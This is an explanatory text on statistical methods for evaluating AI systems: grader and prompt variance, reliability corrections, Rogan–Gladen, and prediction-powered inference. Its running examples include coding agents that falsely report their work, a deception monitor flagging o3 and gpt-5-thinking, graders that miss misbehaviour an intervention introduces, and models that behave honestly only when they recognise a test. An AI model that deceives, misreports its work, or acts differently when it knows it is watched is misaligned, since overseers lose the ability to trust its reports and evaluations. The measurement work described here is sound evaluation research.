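Two studies seem to disagree about how much the wording of the grading prompt matters. In Messing's safety data, wording by itself had almost no effect. But when Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, gave one grader twelve versions of its instructions, the measured rate of harmful responses from DeepSeek V3 ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. The results may differ partly because Messing averaged over three graders. A wording that makes one grader stricter need not affect another in the same way, and this interaction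 between wording and grader accounted for a further 12.4% of the variance in Messing's data. Zhang's range also compares the most extreme of twelve wordings, while a variance describes typical ones.

Zhang's wordings shifted some models more than others, so the error did not cancel out when models were compared. The gap between DeepSeek V3 and GPT-4.1 was 10.1 points under one wording and 32.3 under another. A developer who used only one of these wordings could have reported a narrow interval around the gap it produced.

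The choice of grader often affects scores more than the wording of the prompt. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) found that the choice of grader explained 8.7% of the variance in individual scores, while the prompting strategy explained 1.2%. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), differences in graders' leniency made up more than 94% of the variance of a benchmark average with one grader and one run per scenario. These figures describe the score of a single system. In a comparison between two arms, a grader's leniency cancels out if it applies equally to both. A single grader can also be inconsistent. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) found that noise between repeated gradings accounted for 44.7% of the variance in scores.

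### Reliability across reruns and across fresh scenarios

A developer can put an interval around an effect using only the error variance. Correcting a correlation or a slope requires the reliability, which depends on what the developer counts as a real difference.

Suppose a developer rates an agent's closing summaries from 0 to 100 on many kinds of coding task, such as fixing a failing build or upgrading a library. The sandbox has one scenario for each kind of task, and the agent runs it once. The ratings have a variance of 100, made up of:

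- 40 from real differences between kinds of task
- 30 from differences between scenarios of the same kind
- 30 from differences between runs of the same scenario

If the developer reruns the same scenarios, the two sets of ratings will share the first and second components and correlate at (40 + 30)/100, or 0.70. If the developer instead writes a fresh scenario for each kind, the two sets will share only the first component and correlate at 0.40. Both correlations are reliabilities, but the peculiarities of a scenario count as error only in the second.

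The Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of K measurements:

reliability of the average = K × r / (1 + (K − 1) × r)

where r is the reliability of one measurement. It follows from dividing the error variance by K. With r = 0.40 and eight runs, each on a fresh scenario, the result is 3.2/3.8, or 0.84. The variances give the same answer, since 60/8 is 7.5 and 40/(40 + 7.5) is 0.84.

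| Runs for each kind of task | Reliability for these scenarios | Reliability for scenarios of this kind |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Eight reruns of one scenario | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| One run on each of eight scenarios | 0.92 | 0.84 |

Rerunning one scenario eight times makes the ratings look almost perfectly reliable, but their reliability as a measure of that kind of task is only 0.54. Even infinitely many reruns would raise it only to 40/70, or 0.57. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) makes a similar distinction about its own questionnaire. Correlations of at least 0.965 between runs show that the 25 models answer consistently, but not whether the questionnaire's structure would hold for new models.

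Deployment usually brings tasks that aren't in the sandbox, so reliability across fresh scenarios is normally the relevant measure, though it covers only scenarios like those in the sandbox. Published intervals often cover even less. For example, the published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of agents on 89 command-line tasks, account only for variation between reruns of those tasks. They separated four of the 16 pairs of neighbouring models on the leaderboard. Messing's reanalysis also accounted for the choice of tasks and of the software that runs the agent, and the intervals then overlapped for all 16.

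### Errors that remain after averaging

Averaging can't remove a constant bias or the difference between the sandbox and deployment, and it doesn't always remove noise either. If one grader scores everything, the variance it contributes to the difference between systems stays the same however many scenarios the developer adds. Anand shows that reliability then approaches a ceiling:

ceiling with one grader = V(system) / (V(system) + V(system × grader))

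where V(system) is the variance of real differences between systems and V(system × grader) is the extent to which graders disagree about those differences. For MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended questions, the ceiling was 0.60 with a panel of nine graders and 0.80 with six current models. In a separate comparison that used MT-Bench's own grading instructions and scale, two graders with 30 questions were as reliable as one grader with 77 questions when the target was 0.75. At a target of 0.80, no number of questions was enough for one grader.

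A different test format can remove much of this error. When Anand's graders chose between two outputs instead of rating each one, the ceiling rose to 0.99. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when it was presented first than when it was presented second, but a developer can balance this by running every comparison in both orders.

Runs in the same session may share an error too. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026), a gap of 8.3 percentage points between two arms shrank to 0.2 when the researchers measured both arms together. More runs in the original sessions would have made the estimate more precise without removing the error. Reruns can also return stored replies instead of new ones. This happened in 99.8% of cases in Anand's first attempt to regrade outputs, and it made the graders look perfectly consistent. A developer should check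 that each rerun has a new response identifier.

### Correcting a correlation and a slope

Suppose the developer now uses three or four fresh scenarios for each kind of task, which brings the reliability of the sandbox ratings to about 0.70. Reviewers also rate summaries from real sessions on the same kinds of task, and these ratings have a reliability of 0.50. Across kinds of task, the sandbox and deployment ratings correlate at 0.35.

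Charles Spearman published a correction for this in 1904. Write each recorded rating as a true value plus an error. If the errors are unrelated to the true values and to each other, they leave the covariance of the two ratings unchanged. They do enlarge both standard deviations in the correlation's denominator, each by a factor of 1/√reliability, so

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

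and therefore

corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of one × reliability of the other).

Here the divisor is √(0.70 × 0.50), or 0.59, and the corrected correlation is 0.35/0.59, which is also 0.59. (The two match only because 0.70 × 0.50 happens to equal the observed correlation, 0.35.) The corrected correlation estimates how strongly the two ratings would correlate if the developer could average away all the noise in both.

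The formula can also be used in reverse to find a ceiling for the observed correlation. *From Prompts to Constructs* (2025) gives the example of a measure with a reliability of 0.40, which can't be expected to correlate above √0.40, or 0.63, even with a perfectly measured outcome. The ceiling is the square root of the reliability because only one of the two variables is noisy. This explains how, on one measure in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?* (2026), a model's predictions could correlate at 0.47 with a random half of the human respondents, even though two such halves correlated with each other at only 0.35. The predictions contained no sampling noise, so their ceiling was √0.35, or 0.59.

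For a slope, only noise in the predictor matters, and the correction is

corrected slope = observed slope / reliability of the predictor.

In the earlier version with one run for each kind of task, if deployment ratings rise by 0.20 for each point of sandbox rating, the corrected slope depends on which reliability is used. Dividing by 0.40 gives 0.50, the expected rise for each point of average rating over all scenarios of that kind. Dividing by 0.70, the rerun reliability, gives 0.29, the expected rise for each point of long-run rating on the particular scenario in the sandbox. Both slopes are correct, but a developer who wants the first and divides by the rerun reliability will correct too little.

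### One half of the runs as an instrument for the other

The developer can correct a slope without estimating reliability separately. An instrument, in statistics, is a variable that is related to the true value of a predictor but unrelated to its error. If the errors in two halves of the runs are independent, each half can serve as an instrument for the other:

corrected slope = covariance of deployment rating and half B / covariance of half A and half B

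The halves share only the true values, so their covariance is the variance of the true values. With eight fresh scenarios for each kind of task, four in each half, the variance of a half is 40 + 60/4, or 55. If each half's covariance with the deployment ratings is 20, an ordinary regression on half A gives a slope of 20/55, or 0.36. Using half B as an instrument for half A gives 20/40, or 0.50. The developer can swap the halves and average the two estimates.

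The split removes only the errors that the two halves don't share. If the halves are reruns of the same scenarios, they also share the differences between those scenarios, so their covariance is 70 and the slope is 20/70, or 0.29, the same as before. If one grader rated both halves, its errors remain too. The method also becomes erratic when the halves barely correlate, because it divides by their covariance, which is then close to zero.

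### Objections to the correction

All these corrections assume that the errors are unrelated to the true values, to each other and to the outcome, and that the reliability estimate comes from a comparable population. Critics of Spearman's formula point to cases where it gives impossible or misleading results.

The most visible problem is a corrected correlation above 1. For example, an observed correlation of 0.60 with reliabilities of 0.50 and 0.60 becomes 1.10. This can happen by chance even when the formula's assumptions hold, if the true correlation is close to 1, just as an estimate of a small positive quantity is sometimes negative. A value far above 1 is a sign that an assumption is wrong, often because the reliabilities were underestimated, and capping the result at 1 would hide this. *Tracing Psychometric Inference in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which a standard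 formula underestimated the reliability of scales with only two questions, so the correction inflated the correlations too much.

Correlated errors are more dangerous because the result may look reasonable. In *The Illusion of Robustness*, Zhang, Koyejo and Yang (2026) tested whether a model's uncertainty about a question predicts how much irrelevant text changes its performance. The correlation was 0.66 when they computed both quantities from the same trials, but 0.21 when they used separate trials. Spearman's formula would have raised the 0.66 further, although most of it came from shared noise. Similarly, if errors shared by the sandbox and deployment ratings produced a correlation of 0.10 between unrelated quantities, correcting with reliabilities of 0.70 and 0.50 would raise it to 0.17. Errors shared between reruns instead make the correction too small, because they raise the estimated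 reliability. The formula can't detect shared errors, so the remedy for both problems is to use separate runs, sessions and graders.

Reliability also changes with the population being measured. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a grader with a constant 4.72% error rate and varied only how much the answers differed in quality. A common reliability coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68. In the coding example, a narrower set of tasks might reduce the real variance from 40 to 10 while the error variance stays at 60. Reliability would fall from 0.40 to 0.14, and a developer who kept using 0.40 would multiply the slope by 2.5 instead of 7. For the same reason, correcting a correlation between the effects of different interventions requires the reliability of those effects, which may be far lower than the scores' reliability.

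The reliability estimate may be too uncertain to use in a correction. Gringras (2026), in *Safety Under Scaffolding*, estimated the reliability of a composite of four safety benchmarks at 0.251, with a 95% interval from 0 to 0.879. Correcting the composite's correlation with a perfectly measured outcome would double it at the best estimate and raise it by 7% at the upper end. At the lower end, no correction is possible. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026) estimates a reliability of 0.093 for workers' average ratings by occupation, and presents the resulting ceiling of 0.30 on correlations as dependent on its assumptions. Defenders of the correction can argue that leaving a correlation alone amounts to assuming a reliability of 1, which is usually further from the truth. That is a good reason to report corrected values over a plausible range of reliabilities, but with a range as wide as Gringras's,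 those values would be of little use for a decision.

### Correction widens the interval

Suppose the correlation of 0.35 comes from 30 kinds of task. Its 95% interval runs from −0.01 to 0.63, and the p-value for a correlation of zero is 0.06. If the reliabilities are known exactly, the correction divides the estimate and both ends of the interval by 0.59:

| | Estimate | 95% interval | p-value |
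|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 0.35 | −0.01 to 0.63 | 0.06 |
| Corrected | 0.59 | −0.02 to 1.07 | 0.06 |

The correction raises the estimated correlation, but the evidence that any correlation exists is only as strong as before. A developer who tests the corrected value of 0.59 as if it were an ordinary correlation from 30 cases would get a p-value below 0.001, which is too low.

The reliabilities are also uncertain. A deployment reliability of 0.50 corresponds to a correlation of 0.33 between two halves of the deployment ratings. With 30 kinds of task, the 95% confidence interval for that correlation runs from −0.03 to 0.62, so the deployment ratings could be all noise. To include this uncertainty, the developer can resample the kinds of task many times and repeat the whole calculation, including the reliabilities, each time.

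Unlike a correction, more runs add evidence. If the true correlation is 0.59 and fresh scenarios raised the sandbox reliability from 0.70 to 0.90, the expected observed correlation would rise from 0.35 to 0.40. With 30 kinds of task, a correlation of 0.40 has a p-value of about 0.03. Adding more kinds of task would help more. With 60 of them, a correlation of 0.35 would have a p-value below 0.01.

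## Correcting for a grader that mislabels behaviour

If people label some of the outputs that a grader has labelled, a developer can estimate how often the grader makes systematic mistakes and subtract their expected effect. The outputs with both labels form the validation sample, which papers on language-model graders usually call a calibration set.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction for one rate

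In 1978 Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published a correction for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. For a grader that labels outputs, the correction inverts the earlier formula for the observed rate. The developer subtracts the false-positive rate (1 − specificity) and then divides by J (sensitivity + specificity − 1):

true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / J

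In the coding example, the grader has a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95, and it flags 13.5% of sessions. The corrected rate is (13.5% − 5%)/0.85, or 10%.

The sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, and the interval has to allow for that. Edwards, Zivich and colleagues (2026), in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, give the variance of the corrected rate as the sum of three terms, each divided by J²:

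- observed rate × (1 − observed rate) / number of graded runs
- true rate² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / number of labelled cases
- (1 − true rate)² × specificity × (1 − specificity) / number of labelled non-cases

With 2,000 graded runs and a validation sample of 100 false reports and 100 honest sessions, the 95% interval is 5.1% to 14.9%. A developer who treated the sensitivity and specificity as known would report 8.2% to 11.8%. Grading more runs shrinks only the first term of the variance, and the third term makes up 85% of the total here.

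Edwards and colleagues' example shows how much a corrected estimate can depend on a single error in the validation data. Of 225 pregnant women who took a rapid HIV test, 12 tested positive, or 5.3%. In a separate validation study, the test detected 208 of 221 infections and gave one false positive among 32 uninfected people. Correcting for these error rates gives a prevalence of 2.4%, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. If the test had given two false positives among the 32, the estimate would have been about −1%. A negative estimate means the observed rate is below the assumed false-positive rate, which can happen by chance or because the validation sample does not represent the people tested.

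In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) build a similar interval for language-model graders. They add one success and one failure to each validation count, which helps in small samples. They simulated a grader with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, using 1,000 graded outputs and 200 validation labels. Their 95% intervals contained the true rate about 95% of the time. Intervals around the uncorrected rate almost never did, except at the few true rates where false positives and false negatives cancelled out.

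Lee and colleagues also choose how to split the labels between cases and non-cases. For the coding grader, the best split for estimating a 10% rate is about 6.5 honest sessions for each false report. With 200 labels, this split reduces the standard error from 2.5 to 2.1 points.

### The difference between two arms

If the grader is equally accurate in both arms, the false-positive rate cancels, and the developer can correct the observed difference by dividing it by J. For an observed fall of 4.25 points, the corrected fall is 4.25/0.85, or 5 points. With 2,000 runs in each arm and the same 200 validation labels, its 95% interval is 2.7 to 7.3 points. Uncertainty about the grader's accuracy adds almost nothing to this interval, although it accounted for most of the interval's width for a single rate. An error in the estimated specificity moves both corrected rates by nearly the same amount,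 so most of the error cancels when one rate is subtracted from the other.

In the relative reduction, J cancels and the false-positive rate remains:

relative reduction = 1 − (observed rate with the intervention − false-positive rate) / (observed rate without it − false-positive rate)

The relative reduction is therefore much more sensitive to errors in the specificity. The table shows the same observed rates, 13.5% and 9.25%, corrected using three values for the specificity.

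| Assumed specificity | Corrected difference | Corrected relative reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.93 | 5.1 points | 65% |
| 0.95 | 5.0 points | 50% |
| 0.97 | 4.9 points | 40% |

With 100 labelled honest sessions, the standard error of the specificity is 2.2 points, so errors of this size are common. A developer with a small validation sample can report the corrected difference with some confidence but should give a wide range for the relative reduction.

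### Prediction-powered inference

Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference in 2023. It corrects the grader's average without estimating sensitivity or specificity. People label a random sample of the outputs, and the developer adds the average error on that sample to the grader's overall average:

estimate = grader's average + average of (human label − grader's label) on the labelled sample

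Suppose the grader flags 13.5% of 10,000 sessions as false reports, and people label another 400 sessions drawn at random from the same population. They find 40 false reports, 4 of which the grader missed. The grader also flagged 18 of the 360 honest sessions. It therefore overcounted false reports by 14, or 3.5% of the sample, so the corrected estimate is 13.5% − 3.5% = 10%.

A later version, PPI++, adjusts how much the estimate relies on the grader:

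estimate = human average on the labelled sample + λ × (grader's average on the other outputs − grader's average on the labelled sample)

Setting λ to 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and setting it to 0 gives the estimate from the human labels alone. In this example, the variance is lowest when λ is 0.63. All four methods in the table use the same 400 human labels.

| Method | Standard error of the 10% rate |
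|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 1.50 points |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.40 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 1.21 points |
| PPI++ | 1.02 points |

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* proves that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than Rogan–Gladen for any imperfect grader that does better than chance. It also proves that, when labels are yes or no, no other well-behaved method has lower variance than the best-tuned PPI++. In its simulations, Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those of PPI++ when the grader was right 60% of the time.

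The same paper tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two models' answers. With human labels for about 40 to 50 comparisons, the 90% intervals for a win rate were 27 to 30 points wide with PPI++ and 76 to 96 points wide, nearly the whole scale, with Rogan–Gladen. The usual formula, applied to that many human votes alone, gives a width of about 24 to 26 points. The graders were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46, so PPI++ gained little from their labels, though it limited the damage from their errors.

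These rankings apply to estimates of a single rate. For a difference between arms, Rogan–Gladen can give a narrower interval than PPI++. Suppose people label 400 sessions in each arm, and the grader labels another 10,000 in each. Applying PPI++ to each arm separately gives an interval of 2.4 to 7.6 points for the 5-point fall. Using Rogan–Gladen, with all 800 human labels pooled to estimate one J, gives 3.9 to 6.1 points. The narrower interval relies on the grader being equally accurate in both arms, which applying PPI++ separately does not require.

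### What has to carry over from the validation sample

Rogan–Gladen assumes that the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in the validation sample as in the outputs under test, but the behaviour can be more common in one than in the other. Ordinary prediction-powered inference assumes that the grader's average error is the same in both, which depends on how common the behaviour is in each.

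The difference matters when a developer builds a validation sample to include many cases. If half its sessions contain false reports, the coding grader misses 5% of the sample and wrongly flags 2.5%, so it undercounts by 2.5 points. Prediction-powered inference then adds 2.5 points to the observed 13.5%, giving 16%, which is further from the true 10% than the uncorrected figure. Rogan–Gladen still gives 10%. Lee and colleagues found in simulations that Rogan–Gladen stayed unbiased when the true rate differed between the validation sample and the test, but prediction-powered inference did not.

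The advantage reverses if the new outputs are harder to grade. Suppose the developer measured the grader on short sessions, and its specificity falls to 0.90 on long ones. It will then flag 18% of long sessions when the true rate is 10%, and Rogan–Gladen with the sensitivity and specificity from short sessions will give 15.3%. Prediction-powered inference with a random sample of the long sessions will give 10%, because the labels come from the population the developer is studying.

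A developer can have people label more of the outputs that the grader labels less accurately, as long as the developer knows each output's chance of selection. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, corrects for the uneven sampling by weighting each human label by the inverse of its selection probability. In Kim's calculations, sampling this way reduced the number of human labels needed by up to 12.9% when the grader was much better on one type of output than on another, but by barely 2% when the gap was moderate.

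The correction must also use labels that were not used to develop the grader. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) warns that using the same data to build the predictor and to correct it makes the errors look too small and the intervals too narrow. A developer who has reworded the grading prompt until the grader agrees with 200 human labels needs a different set of labels for the correction.

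Patterns within the data can still be wrong after the overall rate has been corrected. *"You" Is Not Toxic* (2026) studied language models that label hostility in online conversations, and found that they treated comments addressed to "you" as escalation. Correcting for the models' measured error rates did not fix the resulting patterns, because the errors depended on where a comment fell in the conversation. For the same reason, a developer who wants to know whether false reports become more common late in a session needs human labels from both the early and late parts of sessions, even if the overall correction works well.

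### Sharing one validation sample between arms

Reusing one arm's validation sample for the other saves labels, but a small difference in the grader's accuracy between arms can then cause a large error. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that the correction multiplies any mismatch by 1/J. Suppose the developer measures the grader's specificity only without the intervention, and specificity is one point lower with the intervention. The extra mistaken flags raise the intervention arm's observed rate by 0.95 points. This becomes an error of 1.1 points in the corrected rate if J is 0.85, and 3.2 points if J is 0.30. With the larger error, a true fall of 5 points looks like a fall of 1.8 points.

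Fiedler also compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on biology questions with known answers. Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate. The grader, Mistral Large, had a J of 0.38 on Qwen's reasoning but only 0.09 on Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | −12.7 points | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, validated on Qwen only | −33.0 points | −49.3 to −19.4 |
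| Rogan–Gladen, validated on each model | −0.2 points | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| PPI++, validated on each model | 14.9 points | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made the result much worse, and its interval still excluded zero. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval also did not contain the true value.

Fiedler recommends reporting J for each arm and the difference between them, all with intervals. A difference that isn't statistically significant is only weak evidence that the same correction will work for both arms. On mathematics questions, the grader's J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, and the interval for the difference included zero. The models were really within 0.3 points of each other, yet the shared correction put Gemma 8.9 points behind, with an interval of 3.0 to 15.6. Checking whether one labelled sample is enough for both arms also requires labels from both, so sharing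 a sample saves less labelling than it first appears to.

### When human labels alone are better

A developer with a fixed number of human labels could skip the grader and report the average of those labels. Lee and colleagues derive the condition under which Rogan–Gladen gives a more precise estimate than this average, assuming unlimited automated grading. If a grader's sensitivity and specificity are equal, both must be at least 0.85 when half the outputs show the behaviour, 0.93 when 10% do, and 0.99 when 1% do. None of the seven graders they tested on Chatbot Arena met this condition, though GPT-4.1-mini did on an easier benchmark.

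Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, had eight models grade one another's answers to MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. The grades would have reduced the number of human labels needed in only 6 of the 56 pairings, and in none on MMMU-Pro, which includes images. A grader's overall accuracy was a poor predictor of this reduction. Claude Sonnet 5 was right in 84% of its judgements of GPT-5.5, but correcting them would take four times as many human labels as measuring GPT-5.5 directly. Most of GPT-5.5's answers were correct, so a grader could achieve high accuracy by marking nearly every answer correct.

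These comparisons concern Rogan–Gladen. PPI++ can give a bad grader almost no weight, so in large samples it should do no worse than human labels alone. But it has to estimate that weight, and *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) advises against using a grader at all if the squared correlation between its labels and human labels is below 0.2.

### How many labels a rare behaviour needs

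Kim shows that unlimited automated grading can reduce the number of human labels only to

minimum human labels = labels needed without a grader × (1 − squared correlation)

The correlation between the grader's labels and the human labels drops sharply when the behaviour is rare. The table uses the coding grader throughout, and the target standard error is a quarter of the true rate.

| True rate | Squared correlation | Human labels without the grader | Minimum with the grader |
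|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.56 | 144 | 64 |
| 1% | 0.13 | 1,580 | 1,380 |
| 0.1% | 0.015 | 16,000 | 15,700 |

When the behaviour occurs in 10% of sessions, using the grader cuts the number of labels needed by more than half. At 0.1%, it barely reduces that number, because nearly all its flags are mistakes. Comparing two arms takes even more labels, since detecting a fall from 0.1% to 0.05% requires about 47,000 sessions per arm even with a perfect grader.

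The Rogan–Gladen correction has the same difficulty because small errors in the specificity can change its result substantially. When the true rate is 0.1%, the coding grader flags 5.085% of sessions. If the developer believes the specificity is 0.951 instead of 0.950, the corrected rate is 0.22%, and if the developer believes it is 0.949, the corrected rate is below zero. People would have to label 190,000 honest sessions to estimate the specificity with a standard error of even 0.05 percentage points.

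False reports are also hard to find. At a rate of 0.1%, people must read about 100,000 random sessions to find 100 of them. They can't estimate sensitivity by searching only the flagged sessions, because the grader has caught every false report there and its sensitivity would appear to be 100%. Small random samples also tend to give misleading intervals. A sample of 1,000 sessions has a 37% chance of containing no false reports, in which case it can't show how many the grader misses. *Pro-Active Inference* (2026) uses machine-learning predictions to choose which labels to collect, and reports that its intervals contained the true value far less often than they should have on a data set of rare events.

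Checking every flagged session and a random sample of the rest gives a more precise estimate than checking the same number of sessions at random. In the earlier example of 100,000 sessions, checking the 5,085 flags confirms 90 false reports. If reviewers also read 4,800 unflagged sessions and found no false reports, up to about 0.06% of the 94,915 unflagged sessions, or 59, could still contain one. The true rate would then lie between 0.09% and about 0.15%. A random sample of about 9,900 sessions would contain around ten cases and leave a range of roughly 0.05% to 0.19%.

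*A Low-Cost Human-in-the-Loop Investigation of Toxicity on GitHub at Scale* (2026) used a similar design. Software picked out conversations that a language model had probably mislabelled, and people also checked a sample of those the software had passed over. Among 4,800 conversations that the model had called non-toxic, people found four toxic ones, a miss rate of 0.083% (interval 0.023% to 0.213%). At that rate, 100,000 such conversations could include anywhere from 23 to 213 toxic ones.

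A developer who can justify limits on the grader's error rates can use fewer labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) builds such limits into the estimate. This reduced the estimate's variance, especially when labels were scarce, but introduced a small bias.

### When the human labels are wrong

All these methods assume the human labels are correct. Suppose reviewers catch 90% of false reports and wrongly label 2% of honest sessions. Correcting the grader with a random validation sample will then move its estimate towards the reviewers' rate rather than the true one. If an intervention halves the true rate from 10% to 5%, the reviewers' rate falls from 10.8% to 6.4%. The developer will report a fall of 4.4 points, or 41%, with an interval that doesn't account for the reviewers' errors. If the true rate instead falls from 1% to 0.5%, the reported reduction will be only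 15%.

The reviewers' errors also make a good grader look worse than it is. With a true rate of 1%, 10,000 sessions contain 100 false reports. The reviewers catch 90 of these and also label 198 honest sessions as false reports. A perfect grader would flag only 90 of those 288 sessions, so its measured sensitivity would be 31%. At a true rate of 10%, with the same reviewer error rates, it would be 83%. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes the same problem in medicine. When the reference standard is imperfect, measured sensitivity becomes more biased as the condition becomes rarer, and measured specificity becomes more biased as the condition becomes more common. Sensitivity measured against fallible reviewers therefore does not carry over to a population with a different true rate, even if the grader behaves identically.

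OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that human reviewers agreed with an automated fact-checker on 75% of claims. Staff examined the disagreements and found that the fact-checker tended to correctly identify more factual errors than the reviewers had. A correction that assumed the reviewers were right would have counted some of those correctly identified errors as false positives.

A developer can have experts settle the disagreements between the grader and the reviewers, along with a random sample of the agreements. Settling only the disagreements would miss sessions that both mislabelled. The developer can instead estimate the reviewers' own sensitivity and specificity on a smaller set of carefully checked outputs, then use the Rogan–Gladen correction to adjust the rate of the behaviour that the reviewers found. Methods that correct the grader's measured accuracy for reviewer errors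 often assume that the grader and the reviewers make mistakes independently. If the same plausible summary leads both to the same wrong label, the grader will look more accurate than it is.

### OpenAI's deception monitor

OpenAI reported that gpt-5-thinking deceived less often than its predecessor, o3, in several test environments, and then compared the two models on conversations representative of real use. A monitor that read the models' reasoning flagged deception in about 4.8% of o3's responses and 2.1% of gpt-5-thinking's, a 56% reduction. On an internal dataset, 81% of the responses the monitor flagged were deceptive (its precision), and it flagged 84% of the deceptive responses (its recall, or sensitivity).

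OpenAI did not publish corrected rates, so this arithmetic is only illustrative. The monitor flagged 480 of every 10,000 o3 responses. If the 81% precision held for o3's traffic, 389 of these were deceptive and 91 were not. If the monitor caught 84% of deceptive responses, there were 389/0.84, or 463, in total. The true rate would then be 4.6%, and the 91 mistaken flags would come from 9,537 honest responses, a false-positive rate of 0.96%.

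For gpt-5-thinking, the estimated rate of deception depends on whether we assume the grader's precision or its false-positive rate stays the same. If its precision stays the same, 170 of the 210 flags were correct, and the true rate was 2.0%. If its false-positive rate stays the same, about 94 of the 210 flags were mistaken. After adding the deceptive responses the grader missed, the remaining 116 imply 138 deceptive responses, or 1.4%.

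| | o3 | gpt-5-thinking | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged responses | 4.8% | 2.1% | 56% |
| Deceptive responses, same precision | 4.6% | 2.0% | 56% |
| Deceptive responses, same false-positive rate | 4.6% | 1.4% | 70% |

Under the second assumption, precision falls from 81% to 55% although the monitor is no less accurate. Precision depends on how common the behaviour is:

precision = correct flags / (correct flags + mistaken flags)

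When deception becomes rarer, the grader's correct flags fall in proportion. Its mistaken flags come from honest responses, which are about as numerous as before, so a larger share of all flags are mistaken. For the same reason, precision measured on an internal dataset applies to real traffic only if the mix of deceptive and honest responses is similar, or if a change in the false-positive rate happens to offset the difference in the mix.

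Precision would stay at 81% only if the false-positive rate fell from 0.96% to 0.41%. This could happen if most mistaken flags came from borderline conduct, such as overconfident reasoning, that the new training also reduced. It is less likely if the mistaken flags were random errors. People could check whether precision changed by labelling 200 flagged responses from each model. The standard error of each estimate would be about 3 points, small enough to tell 81% from 55%. They would also need to label unflagged responses to check whether the monitor misses more deception in one model than in the other.

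## When the error depends on the intervention

The standard corrections assume that an intervention changes the system's behaviour but not the accuracy of the measurement. If it changes both, part of the measured effect comes from the change in accuracy, and dividing by J or by a reliability enlarges that part too.

### Graders that treat the arms differently

Schultzberg gives the example of a customer-support agent whose replies a language model passes or fails. An intervention raises the true share of good replies from 63% to 65%. On the old system's replies, the grader has a sensitivity (the share of good replies it passes) of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95. On the new system's replies, its sensitivity is 3 percentage points lower, perhaps because the style of the replies has changed.

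Let p₀ and p₁ be the true rates without and with the intervention, and let J describe the grader's accuracy without it. Let a be the change in sensitivity between the arms and b the change in specificity. Subtracting one arm's observed rate from the other's gives

observed difference = J × (p₁ − p₀) + a × p₁ − b × (1 − p₁)

The first term is the true effect, shrunk by J as before. The other two are the bias, and they disappear only if the grader is equally accurate in both arms or if they happen to cancel. In percentage points:

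- shrunken effect = 0.85 × 2.0 = 1.70
- bias = −0.03 × 65 = −1.95
- observed difference = 1.70 − 1.95 = −0.25

The developer sees a small loss instead of a 2-point gain. Dividing by J turns −0.25 into −0.29, which is further from the truth.

Running more tasks makes the wrong answer more certain. Schultzberg calculates that, with a starting rate of 60%, the same fault would reverse the sign of a true 1.6-point gain 58% of the time with 1,000 tasks per arm, and about 99% of the time with 100,000. One known cause of such faults is self-preference, where language models favour their own outputs. Replacing another company's model with one from the grader's own family could therefore look like an improvement, while a small change to the prompt might not cause this error.

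When a behaviour is rare, a change in specificity biases the estimated effect far more than an equal change in sensitivity. Suppose the coding agent's true rate of false reports falls from 10% to 5%, which a grader that is equally accurate in both arms would measure as a fall of 4.25 points. If the intervention lowered the grader's sensitivity by 3 points, the observed rate in that arm would drop by only 0.15 points, but the same reduction in specificity would raise the observed rate by 2.85 points and shrink the measured fall to 1.4 points.

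An intervention can also teach a system to misbehave in ways that the grader misses. If the true rate of false reports stays at 10% but the grader's sensitivity falls from 0.90 to 0.60, the observed rate falls from 13.5% to 10.5%, so the intervention appears to have reduced false reports when it has not.

### Labels from both arms

Human labels from both arms reveal this kind of error, and the Rogan–Gladen correction can then use each arm's own sensitivity and specificity. In the customer-support example, the observed pass rates are 58.55% and 58.30%:

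- without the intervention: (58.55% − 5%) / 0.85 = 63%
- with the intervention: (58.30% − 5%) / 0.82 = 65%

The correction recovers the 2-point gain, but it requires many labels. With 200 labelled replies per arm, the standard error of the difference in sensitivity is about 4 points, so a 3-point difference would usually go undetected. An 80% chance of detecting it requires about 2,800 labels per arm. Even with that many labels and unlimited automated grading, the 95% interval for the corrected gain is 0.2 to 3.8 points. If a developer can justify only a limit on how much the grader's accuracy differs between arms, they will get a range of possible effects instead of a corrected estimate.

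The reviewers shouldn't know which arm an output came from, because their own accuracy could then differ between the arms too.

### A model that behaves better when it recognises a test

Human labels can't correct for a model that behaves differently in the sandbox. If a model stays honest because it recognises a test, a reviewer can correctly label the run as honest, but the model may still deceive people in deployment. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for this recognition, whether or not the model states it.

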